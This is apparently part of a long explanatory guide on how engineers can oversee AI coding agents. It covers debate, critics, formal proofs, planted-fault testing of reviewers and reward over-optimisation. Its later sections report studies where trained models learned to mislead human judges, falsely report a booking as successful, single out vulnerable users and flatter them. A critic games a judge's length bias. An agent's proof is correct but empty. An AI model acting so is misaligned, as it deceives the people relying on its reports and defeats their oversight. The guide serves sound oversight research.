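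People were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The study used only four stories, and the speaking order within each story never changed, so differences between the stories may explain some of the gap. A team can easily guard against an order effect by showing the two sides in opposite orders to different engineers. It could also ask judges to name the evidence behind their verdict. Participants whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others, though this may be because careful readers are more likely to mention evidence.

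### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Debate can fail even with a judge who is never fooled. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described experiments in which people debated tricky physics questions. The dishonest side could build a long, complicated argument that the honest side could not refute briefly. Researchers call this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

Suppose an AI system produces a 100-step argument that the encryption routine is secure. Its opponent can detect that the conclusion is false but not which step is wrong. If only one step is wrong and the rules require the opponent to challenge a single step, a random choice finds the error 1% of the time. In the other 99% of cases, the engineer checks a sound step and approves an insecure routine.

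Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed who has to find the flaw. In their prover-estimator debate, a prover called Alice and an estimator called Bob proceed as follows:

1. Alice splits her claim into smaller claims.
2. Bob states how likely each smaller claim is to be true.
3. Alice picks one of Bob's probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process with that claim until they reach one that a person can judge.

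If neither Alice nor Bob can find the flaw, Bob can give low probabilities to Alice's claims, and she cannot show that any of those probabilities is unreasonable. She therefore loses on average when she hides a flaw in a complicated series of steps. Bob needs only about as much computation as Alice to assign these probabilities.

The drawback is that some correct arguments lose too. Alice can be sure of winning only with a stable argument, one whose conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities. A chain of 100 independent steps that must all hold is unstable, because if the probability of each step falls from 100% to 99%, the probability that all of them hold falls to about 37%. To argue for a change to a program, Alice would do better to offer many tests that each provide some evidence, so that no single test is decisive. If she can't find a stable argument, the change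 is not adopted, which is the safe default unless delay is itself dangerous.

The main theorem in an earlier version of the proof was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three of its authors found and corrected the error. The theorem also takes the human judge's answers to the final small questions as the standard of truth. Liu and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that people would always answer even those questions well, particularly if a debater can choose the wording.

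### AI critics

A critic is a simpler alternative to a full debate. One AI system writes a code change, another lists its faults, and an engineer checks the list. She no longer has to search the whole change, but she must be able to tell real faults from invented ones.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites earlier studies in which AI critics helped people find flaws in summaries and code. The critics also reported problems that did not exist. The paper's own experiments used AI judges to decide whether a stronger model's solutions to programming problems and logic puzzles were right. Adding a critic helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the share of wrong solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right solutions they rejected stayed roughly the same. A single critique gave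 most of the benefit, and further rounds added almost nothing.

The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims. In the two failed pairings, judges checked the solution much less often once they had a critique, and treated the critic's opinion as evidence. This explanation is promising, but five pairings are too few to establish a rule. An engineer could easily make the same mistake, so the team should ask critics for faults she can test. "This function is insecure" is hard for her to test, but she can run an input that the critic says will make the function reveal another customer's address.

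False alarms can take up more of her time than real faults. Suppose a critic flags 80% of faulty changes and 10% of sound ones. Of the day's 400 changes, 20 are faulty. The critic will flag 16 of those and 38 sound changes, so about 70% of its warnings are false. Checking all 54 warnings at ten minutes each takes nine of the 40 hours that the engineers have for review. That is worthwhile if they check every warning properly, but the four faulty changes that the critic missed will look safer than they did before.

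A critic can also learn to win by exploiting its judge's biases. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) found in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that a critic in training soon won almost every debate by writing at length, because its AI judge favoured long answers. Limiting each critique to at most 150 words prevented this but left less room for genuine but complicated objections.

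### Proofs that a computer checks

A machine-checked proof can replace almost all of the person's work. Someone writes the claim and every step of its proof in a formal language, and a program checks that each step follows from the ones before. AI systems can write such proofs too, and the program checks them the same way. This helps most when a proof is too long for one person to check, as with the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose human-written proof fills thousands of pages.

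People can trust a machine-checked proof without following it, but someone has to judge whether the formal statement matches what people meant. This is fairly easy for Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. A reader can compare that one line with its formal version. The check is much harder for the classification of finite simple groups, which states that every such group, a basic building block of symmetry, is on a certain list. The formal statement has to define everything on the list, including 26 exceptional groups, and a mistake in one definition could turn it into a different theorem.

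A company can make the same kind of mistake with a far simpler statement. Suppose the engineers want to be sure that nobody can read a message without the key, and an agent offers a proof about its encryption routine. Write E for encrypting, D for decrypting, k for the key and m for the message. The agent proves that for every k and m:

- D(k, E(k, m)) = m

In words, decrypting an encrypted message always gives back the original. That sounds reassuring, and any working routine must satisfy it. But suppose the agent's routine does nothing at all, so that E(k, m) = m and D(k, m) = m. The proof then takes one line:

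- D(k, E(k, m)) = D(k, m) = m

The computer accepts the proof because it is correct, but the routine sends every message in plain text. The agent has proved that the right person can read the message, while the engineers wanted to know that nobody else can.

The team can catch this kind of mistake by trying the statement on routines it knows are bad. If the statement is true of a routine that does nothing, it is too weak. A cryptographer should judge the final wording, which is a much smaller job than judging the routine. The team can use the same wording for later versions of the routine.

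Sometimes the engineers can avoid the cryptography altogether. If the redesign was only meant to make the routine faster, they can ask for a proof that the old and new versions give the same output for every key and message. The Python expert can understand that statement, and she can rely on the experts who approved the old version. But the proof covers only what the statement mentions. The new routine could give the same output but take slightly longer with some keys than with others, and an attacker who timed it might learn something about the key.

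### The judgment that remains

Each method leaves the engineer with a different job:

| Method | What she still has to judge | How a bad case can get through |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | Each small answer, and whether the answers settle the case | Nobody asks the question that matters |
| Low-bandwidth oversight | A few words or pixels at a time, under rules that someone else must judge | Harmless pieces add up to a harmful plan |
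| Debate | Who is right about one narrow claim, and whether the case depends on it | The wrong side is more persuasive, or its argument is too tangled to refute |
| AI critic | Whether each reported fault is real | The critic misses a fault and she takes its silence as approval |
| Machine-checked proof | Whether the formal statement says what the team meant | The proof is correct but proves the wrong thing |

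For the encryption routine, I would start with the proof that the old and new versions agree, because the engineer would be judging something she already understands. If the redesign was meant to change the output, a cryptographer has to judge the statement that is proved instead, and the other methods can at best help the cryptographer work faster.

Whichever method the team chooses, it can measure two kinds of error separately, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) does in its analysis of people who check an AI's claims. A person can do a check properly and still pass a false claim, or can do the check wrongly. If the first happens at most 10% of the time and the second at most 5%, a false claim survives one check at most 15% of the time, and three independent checks at most about 0.3% of the time. But if an engineer does all three checks and misunderstands encryption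 in the same way each time, the checks are not independent, and three may catch few more false claims than one.

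## Noticing during live work that an overseer is out of their depth

An engineer who passed her tests in Python can still come across a Python change she cannot judge. Nobody knows the right verdict on a live change while she is reading it, so the team has to look for indirect signs of trouble. The easiest signs to collect are how sure she says she is, how long she takes and what she checks.

### Confidence, time and checking

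Dissanayake and colleagues could test these signs because they knew which code was faulty. Each of their 36 programmers did six short Python tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds. Each round had one task with sound code, one with a silent fault and one with a visible fault. The silent faults passed the automatic checks, which participants knew covered only basic functions. After the first round, participants saw how their solutions had done.

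They fixed the silent fault in 10 of 36 first-round tasks (28%) and 18 of 35 second-round tasks (51%). Some of the improvement may have come from suspicion, since one participant said the first results suggested there might be a trap in the questions.

Participants' confidence ratings were a poor warning of the silent fault. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the fault survived (79%), participants rated their confidence that the solution met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. An alarm set to go off at 3 or below would have caught only the other nine. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) had 86 programmers judge AI-written statements about what a piece of code does. The programmers correctly judged about 74% of the correct statements and 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in their judgments of both kinds.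 A team should therefore act when an engineer says she is unsure, but take little reassurance from her saying she is sure.

Asking participants how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work was more useful. The sixteen who fixed one silent fault and missed the other rated themselves, on average, 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they succeeded. These ratings were informative only when compared with the same person's usual rating, because people use the scale differently.

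The time participants spent on a task was even more informative about whether they had fixed the silent fault. They spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not, although part of the extra time probably went on the repair. Comparing times across different kinds of work would be misleading. Participants spent an average of 8.7 minutes on the task with the hardest fault, which only one of 12 fixed, and 6.1 minutes on the task with the easiest, which nine of 12 fixed.

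Quick acceptance is a warning sign among students too. Hutchison, Patel and colleagues found in *To Tab or Not to Tab* (2026) that students who more often accepted an AI's code suggestions with a single keystroke did worse on questions testing their attention, while those who looked at suggestions for longer did better. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi suggest watching for review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same, or that stop rising with the complexity of the work. An engineer may also speed up because she has improved, so a drop in review time alone is only a reason to test her.

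Counting an overseer's checks would not help much in noticing that she is out of her depth. In one task, the code had to add up customers' charges and subtract their refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would expose this, because the total should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example could not. Across the 71 tasks with silent faults, participants did some extra checking in 65, but they tested a risk specific to the task in only 40. In 35 of those 40, they produced evidence that could have exposed the fault, but in five of the 35 they failed to see what it meant. Extra checking was equally common in both rounds, although the share of faults fixed nearly doubled.

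The team therefore needs to know what a check could have revealed, and can ask the engineer to note with each approval what she would have seen if the change had been faulty. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly recommends requiring a reason for agreeing with an AI as well as for disagreeing, and auditing a sample of the agreements.

Monitoring an overseer's body looks like a waste of money so far. Participants wore smart glasses that tracked their gaze and a watch that recorded their heart rate and breathing. Gaze did not reliably separate successes from failures once the researchers compared each person with themselves, and the watch's measurements did not separate them at all. Participants who fixed a silent fault typed nothing for 62% of the task, compared with 43% for those who did not, so a manager who took an idle keyboard as a sign of slacking could easily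 have singled out people who were thinking.

A recent success is also weak evidence that an overseer is alert. When a silent fault came straight after a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 tasks (50%). When one sound task came between the two, they fixed it in 1 of 11 (9%). Only six people were in the second group, and the two groups faced a different mix of tasks, although the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for each task's difficulty. If the result holds up, a visible failure may keep an engineer careful for little more than one change.

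### Scoring how unfamiliar a change is

Software can also examine the change instead of the engineer. This is useful because, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), developers rarely watch agents work and rely on ad hoc cues when they do.

A novelty score measures how far a new case lies from familiar ones. The program describes each change by facts such as its language, length, libraries and the parts of the system it touches, then searches the engineer's record for similar changes on which she has proved reliable:

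- novelty = average distance to the five most similar changes in her record

The team might set the alarm so that 95% of the changes familiar to an engineer don't trigger it. Under the routing plan, the engineers review 160 changes a day, so about eight would trigger the alarm even if all of them were familiar. The alarm has to compare each change with the engineer's own record, because code that resembles an AI agent's training data may still be new to her.

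An unusual change may be sound, and the score is useful only if her judgment gets worse as it rises. The team can check this by comparing her test results on changes with low and high scores. Fingerprint examiners offer a rough parallel. The Houston Forensic Science Center, a crime laboratory, slips test cases into its examiners' ordinary work. Researchers ran 373 of the test fingerprints through software that rates image quality. The laboratory reached the right result on 68% of the good prints but only 31% of the worst, according to CSAFE's *Latent Print Quality in Blind Proficiency Testing* (2025). The quality rating came from the image alone, so the laboratory could have used it as a warning before anyone reached a conclusion.

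The image quality score predicted where the whole process would fail, but it did not show that an examiner was out of their depth. Image quality is not the same as novelty, and the examiners did not cause every failure. The correct person was often missing from the candidates that the fingerprint database returned. When the correct person did appear, examiners missed the match only twice.

### Asking a second engineer

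Two engineers can review the same change without seeing each other's verdicts. If they disagree, at least one is wrong, and the change can go to a third reviewer.

Suppose two overseers each catch 80% of faults and wrongly reject 6% of sound changes, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 2 × 0.80 × 0.20 = 32% of faulty changes and 2 × 0.06 × 0.94 ≈ 11% of sound ones. If 5% of changes are faulty, only about 13% of their disagreements will involve a fault. Disagreement is still a useful warning, because a change they disagree on is more than twice as likely to be faulty as the average change.

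In some firearms cases at the Houston laboratory, a second examiner studies the bullets or cartridge cases without seeing the first examiner's notes. Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019) report in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* that the two examiners reached different conclusions in 8 of 40 such cases. They resolved every disagreement through discussion, without a third examiner, though this does not prove that they were right.

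Reviewing 15 of the engineers' 150 most important changes a second time would take 165 of the 340 minutes that the routing plan left spare each day. A random sample is enough to show whether one engineer disagrees with colleagues unusually often, but the team needs a specialist's verdict to find out who was right.

Disagreement doesn't help when both engineers make the same mistake. In the hardest fault in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, code meant to merge overlapping classes in the same room also merged classes that followed one another. Eleven of the 12 people given this task failed to fix it. Across all the tasks, participants missed 61% of silent faults, so if errors were independent, two reviewers would both miss a fault 37% of the time. For two people picked at random from those 12, the chance that both failed to fix this fault is 83%.

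A novelty score would probably stay low too, because a short function that compares times looks like ordinary code. Adding an AI reviewer may not help either, since AI monitors can share blind spots with the agents they oversee, as Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) warn in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*. Somebody has to know the right answer in advance to discover such an error.

### Planted errors at airports

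Airports use threat image projection to create cases with known answers. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener presses the alarm button, the system displays a message that the threat was artificial, and she examines the bag again without the added image. Airports that use the method typically add threats to 1% to 4% of bags. In the European Union, screeners who score below a set threshold must take extra training.

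Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, studied 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at one airport over four years. They compared the screeners' scores with their results in 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past them. Screeners who caught more planted images also did better in the covert tests. A planted-image score one standard deviation higher went with almost 50% higher odds of passing, which would turn a 79% chance into about 85%.

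Screeners caught a larger share of planted images than of real items, so the score is better for comparing screeners than for estimating how many real threats they catch. The images also vary widely in difficulty, and a screener can score well by luck. Each screener had to see about 100 planted images before roughly 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. Later in the study, each had to see nearly twice as many, because average scores had risen above 90%, which made it hard to tell good screeners from very good ones. The screeners may have improved or learned to recognize the images.

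About one in six planted images looks fake, for example because a bomb lies at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) had 83 screeners examine 600 images and found that poorly aligned threats were easier to catch. But it estimated that removing the problem would raise the airport's overall miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%. Screeners' familiarity with the planted items may be a bigger worry. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger, 2019) used items that officers knew from training for an easy version of the screening task and new items for a hard version.

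Planted errors can also show when a person's judgment is getting worse. CASRA (2018), a Swiss security research centre, cites a study in which screeners' detection of planted images fell after ten minutes when the workload was high.

### Blind tests in a crime laboratory

The Houston laboratory's test cases look like ordinary police work, with invented suspects and case numbers. A quality division separate from the examiners prepares them and aims to make them 5% of the caseload. By the end of 2018, examiners had completed 901 test cases and recognised 51 of them as tests. The laboratory rated every result satisfactory.

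Examiners noticed small details that gave tests away. Some forms had handwriting too neat for a police officer, so the quality staff began writing with their weaker hand. One crowbar had fingerprints where nobody would normally hold it. One examiner correctly identified a test because the gun "smelled familiar", although she had never handled it.

The perfect record is less impressive than it sounds, because "satisfactory" did not always mean "correct". In *Blind testing in firearms*, Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022) describe 51 test cases in which examiners compared bullets and cartridge cases. The examiners never declared a false match or wrongly ruled out a true one. But they called 31% of the true matches and 74% of the true non-matches inconclusive, which the laboratory accepts if the evidence is too poor to support a firmer answer. Some of the evidence was deliberately difficult,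 so many of these inconclusive answers were probably justified.

An engineer is also right to escalate a change she can't judge. But if the team counts only her wrong verdicts, she can get a perfect score by escalating everything. Her record should show separately how many planted faults she caught, missed and escalated.

Apollo Research has planted faults in agents' work to test the AI monitors of Anthropic and OpenAI. Pistillo and colleagues, who work at Apollo, say that AI companies have published no comparable test of the people who review their agents' work. They propose extending the tests to these reviewers and reporting the share of planted faults that gets past both the monitors and the reviewers. To measure that share, testers have to plant the faults before any monitor sees the work. If a monitor flags 70% of faults and people catch 80% of those it flags, together they catch 56%.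 A test that put the faults straight into the reviewers' queue would give a figure of 80%.

### Setting the alarm

Each engineer reviews about 20 changes a day under the routing plan. If the team adds one planted fault a day, she will have judged 20 planted faults in four weeks. If she caught 80% of the faults in her qualification test, she should catch about 16 of these, but luck alone could easily make it 14 or 18. The team could raise an alert if she catches 12 or fewer.

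The chance of exactly x catches out of n, if her true catch rate is p, is:

- P(x) = C(n, x) × pˣ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ

C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose which x faults she catches. Adding up the chances for every x from 0 to 12 gives the probability of an alarm. The table compares this rule with rules for larger numbers of planted faults.

| Planted faults | Alarm if she catches | Alarm at a true rate of 80% | At 70% | At 60% | Time needed |
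|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 or fewer | 3% | 23% | 58% | 4 weeks |
| 40 | 26 or fewer | 2% | 30% | 79% | 8 weeks |
| 100 | 72 or fewer | 3% | 70% | over 99% | 20 weeks |

With 20 planted faults, the rule rarely flags a good reviewer, but it misses a fall to 60% about four times in ten. With 100 faults, it would almost certainly detect that fall, but she could do poor work for up to five months first. Planting faults more often would give the team an answer sooner, but the tests would take up more of her time and she would be more likely to notice them.

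The team can measure the group's catch rate much faster than any one engineer's. Together, eight engineers judge 160 planted faults in four weeks, which is enough to measure the group's rate to within about 6 percentage points. If the rate fell across the group, perhaps because a new version of the agent writes more convincing code, the team would notice long before it could be sure about any one person.

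Even when all eight engineers still catch 80%, there is a 23% chance that at least one sets off the alarm in any four-week period. The team also can't tell from an alarm what kind of fault the engineer misses. Twenty faults spread over four types of change leave only five per type, so the team should concentrate them where a miss would do the most harm. It should also space them out, because an engineer who has just caught one may be unusually careful with the next.

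### Waiting for real faults to surface

Real failures don't have to be staged, and they can reveal a blind spot that nobody thought to test. But they take time to appear, and by then the damage is done. They may also be too few to show a change in the engineer's performance. In four weeks she reviews about 400 changes, of which 20 are faulty at the usual rate of 5%. She misses four of these if she catches 80%, and eight if she catches 60%. If half of the missed faults come to light within the month, the team sees two failures in the first case and four in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

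Each failure is worth tracing back to the review that passed it. The team can then plant variations of the fault in later work to see whether other engineers miss them too. Planted faults should also come from outsiders, such as a security firm or another company's incident reports, because a team that shares a blind spot will not think to test for it.

### What monitoring does to the people monitored

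Mitchell and colleagues point out that records of an overseer's behaviour are a form of workplace surveillance, which an employer can reuse to rate staff. They also warn of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less reliable once people try to score well on it. An engineer whose manager counts the minutes she spends reviewing each change can leave one open while she does something else. If her bonus depends on catching planted faults, she may start looking for signs that a fault was planted rather than for faults in general.

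Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores on planted images. The system at the airport in Buser and colleagues' study recorded only how many threats each screener caught and gave no usable false alarm rate. The engineers' team should also record false alarms, which in their case are rejections of sound changes.

The Houston laboratory made a game of spotting the tests. An examiner who correctly identifies a test case and explains how they recognized it gets a Starbucks gift card, while one who guesses wrong pays a dollar. The quality staff use the explanations to make better tests. The engineers' team could copy this, and could have an AI agent write the planted faults to match the style of the surrounding code. The team should tell the engineers that it plants faults, what it records about each engineer, and who sees the records.

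A planted fault must never reach customers. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends blocking test actions before they take effect, whatever the reviewer decides. For the engineers, this means the software discards every planted change, even an approved one. The reviews take 88 minutes a day across the team (8 × 11), and somebody also has to prepare the faults. Hundl and colleagues estimate that a programme like Houston's needs at least two full-time staff.

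### After an alarm

An alarm about a single change, such as a high novelty score or a disagreement, is fairly easy to deal with because the change can wait or go to a more competent judge. If an agent is already acting, someone should pause it first and investigate afterwards. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began looking at it three minutes later, but 2.5 hours passed before anyone stopped the run.

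An alarm about an engineer needs more care. Suppose that in any four weeks, one engineer in ten has slipped to a 60% catch rate while the rest remain at 80%. About two-thirds of alarms will then be real and a third bad luck. An alarm is therefore enough reason to stop the engineer from approving the affected types of change alone, but not to conclude that she has lost her skill. She should take a longer test and keep reviewing the other types in the meantime.

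The faults she missed may show what went wrong. If most were in large changes, the entry for large changes on her list was probably too generous. If they came late in the day, she may need a break or a different rotation. Mitchell and colleagues suggest both, along with retraining. If her colleagues missed the same faults, the problem is unlikely to be hers, and the whole team should stop approving that type of change until it knows why the faults were missed.

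The team also has to review the changes she has already approved. Rereading all 400 from the past four weeks would take about 73 hours, so the team should start with those that can still be undone and would do the most damage if faulty. Somebody else has to do the rereading, which leaves fewer people for new work, so the agents should submit fewer changes until it is finished.

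## Preventing a trained system from exploiting overseers' errors

If the company also trains its agents on the engineers' verdicts, each wrong approval makes the agents more likely to write similar faulty changes.

### How selection finds an overseer's mistakes

Training on approval samples many outputs and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. An output can score well because it is good or because the overseer overrates it, and training reinforces both. The system can therefore come to exploit the overseer's errors without intending to deceive, much as bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic through selection.

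Suppose an engineer scores 100 candidate changes, and training favours the one with the top score. Each score combines the true quality of the change with her error:

- score = quality + error

The changes' quality follows a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Ninety of the changes are familiar, and her errors on those have a standard deviation of 0.5. The other ten are unfamiliar, and her errors on those have a standard deviation of 2. Her errors on unfamiliar changes tend to be larger in both directions, but she doesn't overrate those changes on average.

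Only one change in ten is unfamiliar, yet an unfamiliar change gets the top score about two times in three. The average share of a score that is error depends on the two variances (the squares of the standard deviations):

- share = error variance ÷ (quality variance + error variance)

This is 4 ÷ 5, or four fifths, for unfamiliar changes and 0.25 ÷ 1.25, or one fifth, for familiar ones. When an unfamiliar change wins, its score averages about 4.1, but its true quality averages only 0.8. When a familiar change wins, the averages are 3.0 and 2.4. The winner's true quality averages 1.3 overall, but it would have averaged 2.2 if the engineer had ignored the unfamiliar changes.

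After training, the next batch may well contain more than ten unfamiliar changes. An engineer who was well inside her competence domain when training began can therefore end up outside it, even though nobody has changed her job.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that this happens with real people. The researchers trained small language models to win approval, then asked people to judge answers from before and after the training. In a reading task, 35 people had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was right, after seeing the model's argument for its choice. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests.

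For the reading task, the reward came from a second model that predicted people's judgments, either of similar arguments or of chatbot answers in general. For the programming task, the researchers rewarded programs that passed two very simple tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly checked programs with such tests.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Catch rate before, after | Wrong verdicts before, after |
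|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 59.0%, 34.9% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Reading, judgments of chatbot answers | 9.4 points | 53.3%, 29.8% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 70.4%, 52.1% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

The models' answers were barely more accurate after training. The catch rates cover only questions that a model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions cannot explain why the rates fell. People also spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds on average, up from 540), so laziness does not explain it either. Those programs were harder to read, so people relied more on their own tests, which faulty programs often passed.

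When the researchers instead rewarded models for answers that were actually correct, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, not training in general. The models were small and the time limits short, so the experiment does not show how well an expert with an hour would judge a current system's answers.

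Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. A similar probe had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but theirs did little better than guessing. A team should therefore not trust a detector tested only on models deliberately trained to produce flawed work.

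### Learning whom to mislead

Companies can also train on ratings from ordinary users, which are free and plentiful. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this with simulated users, played by other AI models. In one task, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and hit an error the user could not see. Users gave poor ratings when they heard about the error, so the chatbot learned to say the booking had succeeded.

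In another task, users asked for advice about personal problems. Only 2% of them rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour, but it learned to recognise those users from their background descriptions and gave good advice to almost everyone else. Its results on standard tests for flattery and toxic language were no worse than before training. A reviewer who read 100 random conversations would have a 13% chance of missing these vulnerable users entirely.

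Two remedies partly failed. Mixing in data from ordinary safety training made little difference, even when it made up three quarters of the total. Having another AI remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some tasks, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about the ticket and started talking users out of the trip, a subtler fault that still earned good ratings.

The researchers built the vulnerability into the simulated users, so the experiment shows that a model can learn through training to find vulnerable people, but not how common such people are. Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are harder to target because the model usually has no information about them. The engineers' team can keep this advantage by hiding from the agents who will review a change.

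### Sycophancy

A sycophantic system tells people what they want to hear at the expense of the truth. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because the model had become too flattering. According to the company's statement in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward had weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI said that its automated tests had generally looked good and that the few users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers had been uneasy about its tone. The testers' unease was a better warning than the user trial's results, because the trial measured much the same thing as the new reward.

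Paid raters can have the same bias. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. Researchers disagree about how much these preferences are to blame for sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues that most of the evidence is observational and does not separate the effect of the reward from that of the training method. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) disputes the usual explanation and distinguishes a model that abandons a right answer under pressure from one that abandons a wrong answer. A test that counts only how often a model gives in would miss this difference.

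Sycophancy does the most harm when the user is mistaken. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) compared two versions of an AI assistant, one more sycophantic than the other. On questions that contained a misconception, the more sycophantic version gave the more accurate answer 23% of the time, and the less sycophantic one did so 68% of the time. There was no clear difference on open questions.

Even an unbiased overseer can be misled by selected evidence. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) argues that a sycophantic system picks examples that fit what the user already believes. Suppose an engineer thinks a function handles every date correctly and asks an agent for test cases. If the agent offers only dates on which the function works, each success makes her more confident, although she has learned nothing about the dates it left out. Her reasoning would be sound if the dates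 were a random sample. She can guard against this by choosing the dates herself or having a program draw them at random.

### When tired approvals become training data

Mitchell and colleagues argue that fatigue and training could reinforce each other. If a tired overseer approves an agent's plan because it reads well, and the company counts the approval as a success, training favours confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. These make the next overseer even less careful.

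Parts of this loop have good support. Companies do train on human feedback, and Wen and colleagues' experiments show that training against a weak check can make faulty work harder to catch. The reviewers Yu and colleagues studied commented less on agents' code as they gained experience, although better code may explain some of that. No one has demonstrated the whole loop. Mitchell and colleagues call it a potential loop and report no experiment on it. Researchers could test it directly by training one copy of an agent on verdicts from rested reviewers and another on verdicts from tired ones, then comparing how many faults a fresh group of reviewers catches in each copy's work.

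The first step alone is reason to be careful. If an engineer's catch rate falls from 80% to 60%, twice as many faulty changes enter the training data as examples of good work. The breaks and rotations that Mitchell and colleagues propose may help her stay alert, but whether or not they do, the team can keep doubtful verdicts out of the training data. It might train only on verdicts within an engineer's competence domain and exclude those from any period in which she missed too many planted errors. Verdicts excluded from training can still be good enough to decide what happens to small, reversible changes.

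### Keeping the system close to where it started

Developers often limit how far training can move a system from a reference model, usually the same system before this stage of training. They subtract a penalty from the reward:

- objective = average reward − β × KL
- KL = Σ π(y|x) × log(π(y|x) ÷ π_ref(y|x))

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the trained system gives answer y to request x, π_ref(y|x) is the corresponding probability for the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The sum runs over all possible answers, and developers average the result over many requests. KL, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the two models behave identically. It grows as the trained system more often gives answers that the reference model rarely gives.

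In the earlier example, unfamiliar changes made up a tenth of the candidates but about two thirds of the winners. If training raised their share of the agents' output by the same amount, this shift alone would give a KL divergence of ⅔ × log(⅔ ÷ 0.1) + ⅓ × log(⅓ ÷ 0.9), or about 0.93. The penalty therefore discourages the kind of shift that takes an engineer outside her competence.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as training moves further from the reference. Human ratings would have cost too much, so a large reward model stood in for people, and smaller models learned to predict its preferences. As the researchers selected harder for the small models' scores, the large model's score first rose and then fell. When they picked the best of several answers, the large model's score followed this curve, where d is the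 square root of KL:

- true score = d × (a − b × d)

The constants a and b depend on the small model and its training data. If a is 1 and b is 0.25, the true score peaks at d = 2 and returns to its starting value at d = 4, while the small model's score keeps rising. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, but at larger KL values.

Among the engineer's 100 changes, a higher score can mean worse work. Changes that score 3 have an average quality of about 1.6, while those that score 4 average only 1.1 because they are much more likely to be unfamiliar.

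In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty did not improve the true score at any given distance from the reference. It had much the same effect as stopping training early, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings. Some newer methods train directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found over-optimisation in these methods too.

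More human judgments help, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) found that the possible gain grows roughly with √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the KL divergence that developers allow. When K is large enough that only M limits the gain, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the possible gain by only about 41%. The study's "true" scores came from a large AI model, so any errors that people share could make the real limit tighter.

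A low average KL can also hide a large change in a few cases. If a chatbot behaves very differently with 2% of its users, with a KL of 5 each, they add only 0.1 to the average. The team should measure KL separately for different types of change and look at the largest values as well as the average.

### Marking down uncertain scores

The team can also lower a score when the engineer's judgment is likely to be poor:

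- adjusted score = score − c × estimated spread of error

With c = 1, the penalty lowers the score of each familiar change in the example by 0.5 and each unfamiliar one by 2. An unfamiliar change then scores highest about one time in four instead of two in three. However, the best of the 100 changes really is unfamiliar one time in ten, and the penalty makes the agents less likely to learn from it in those cases.

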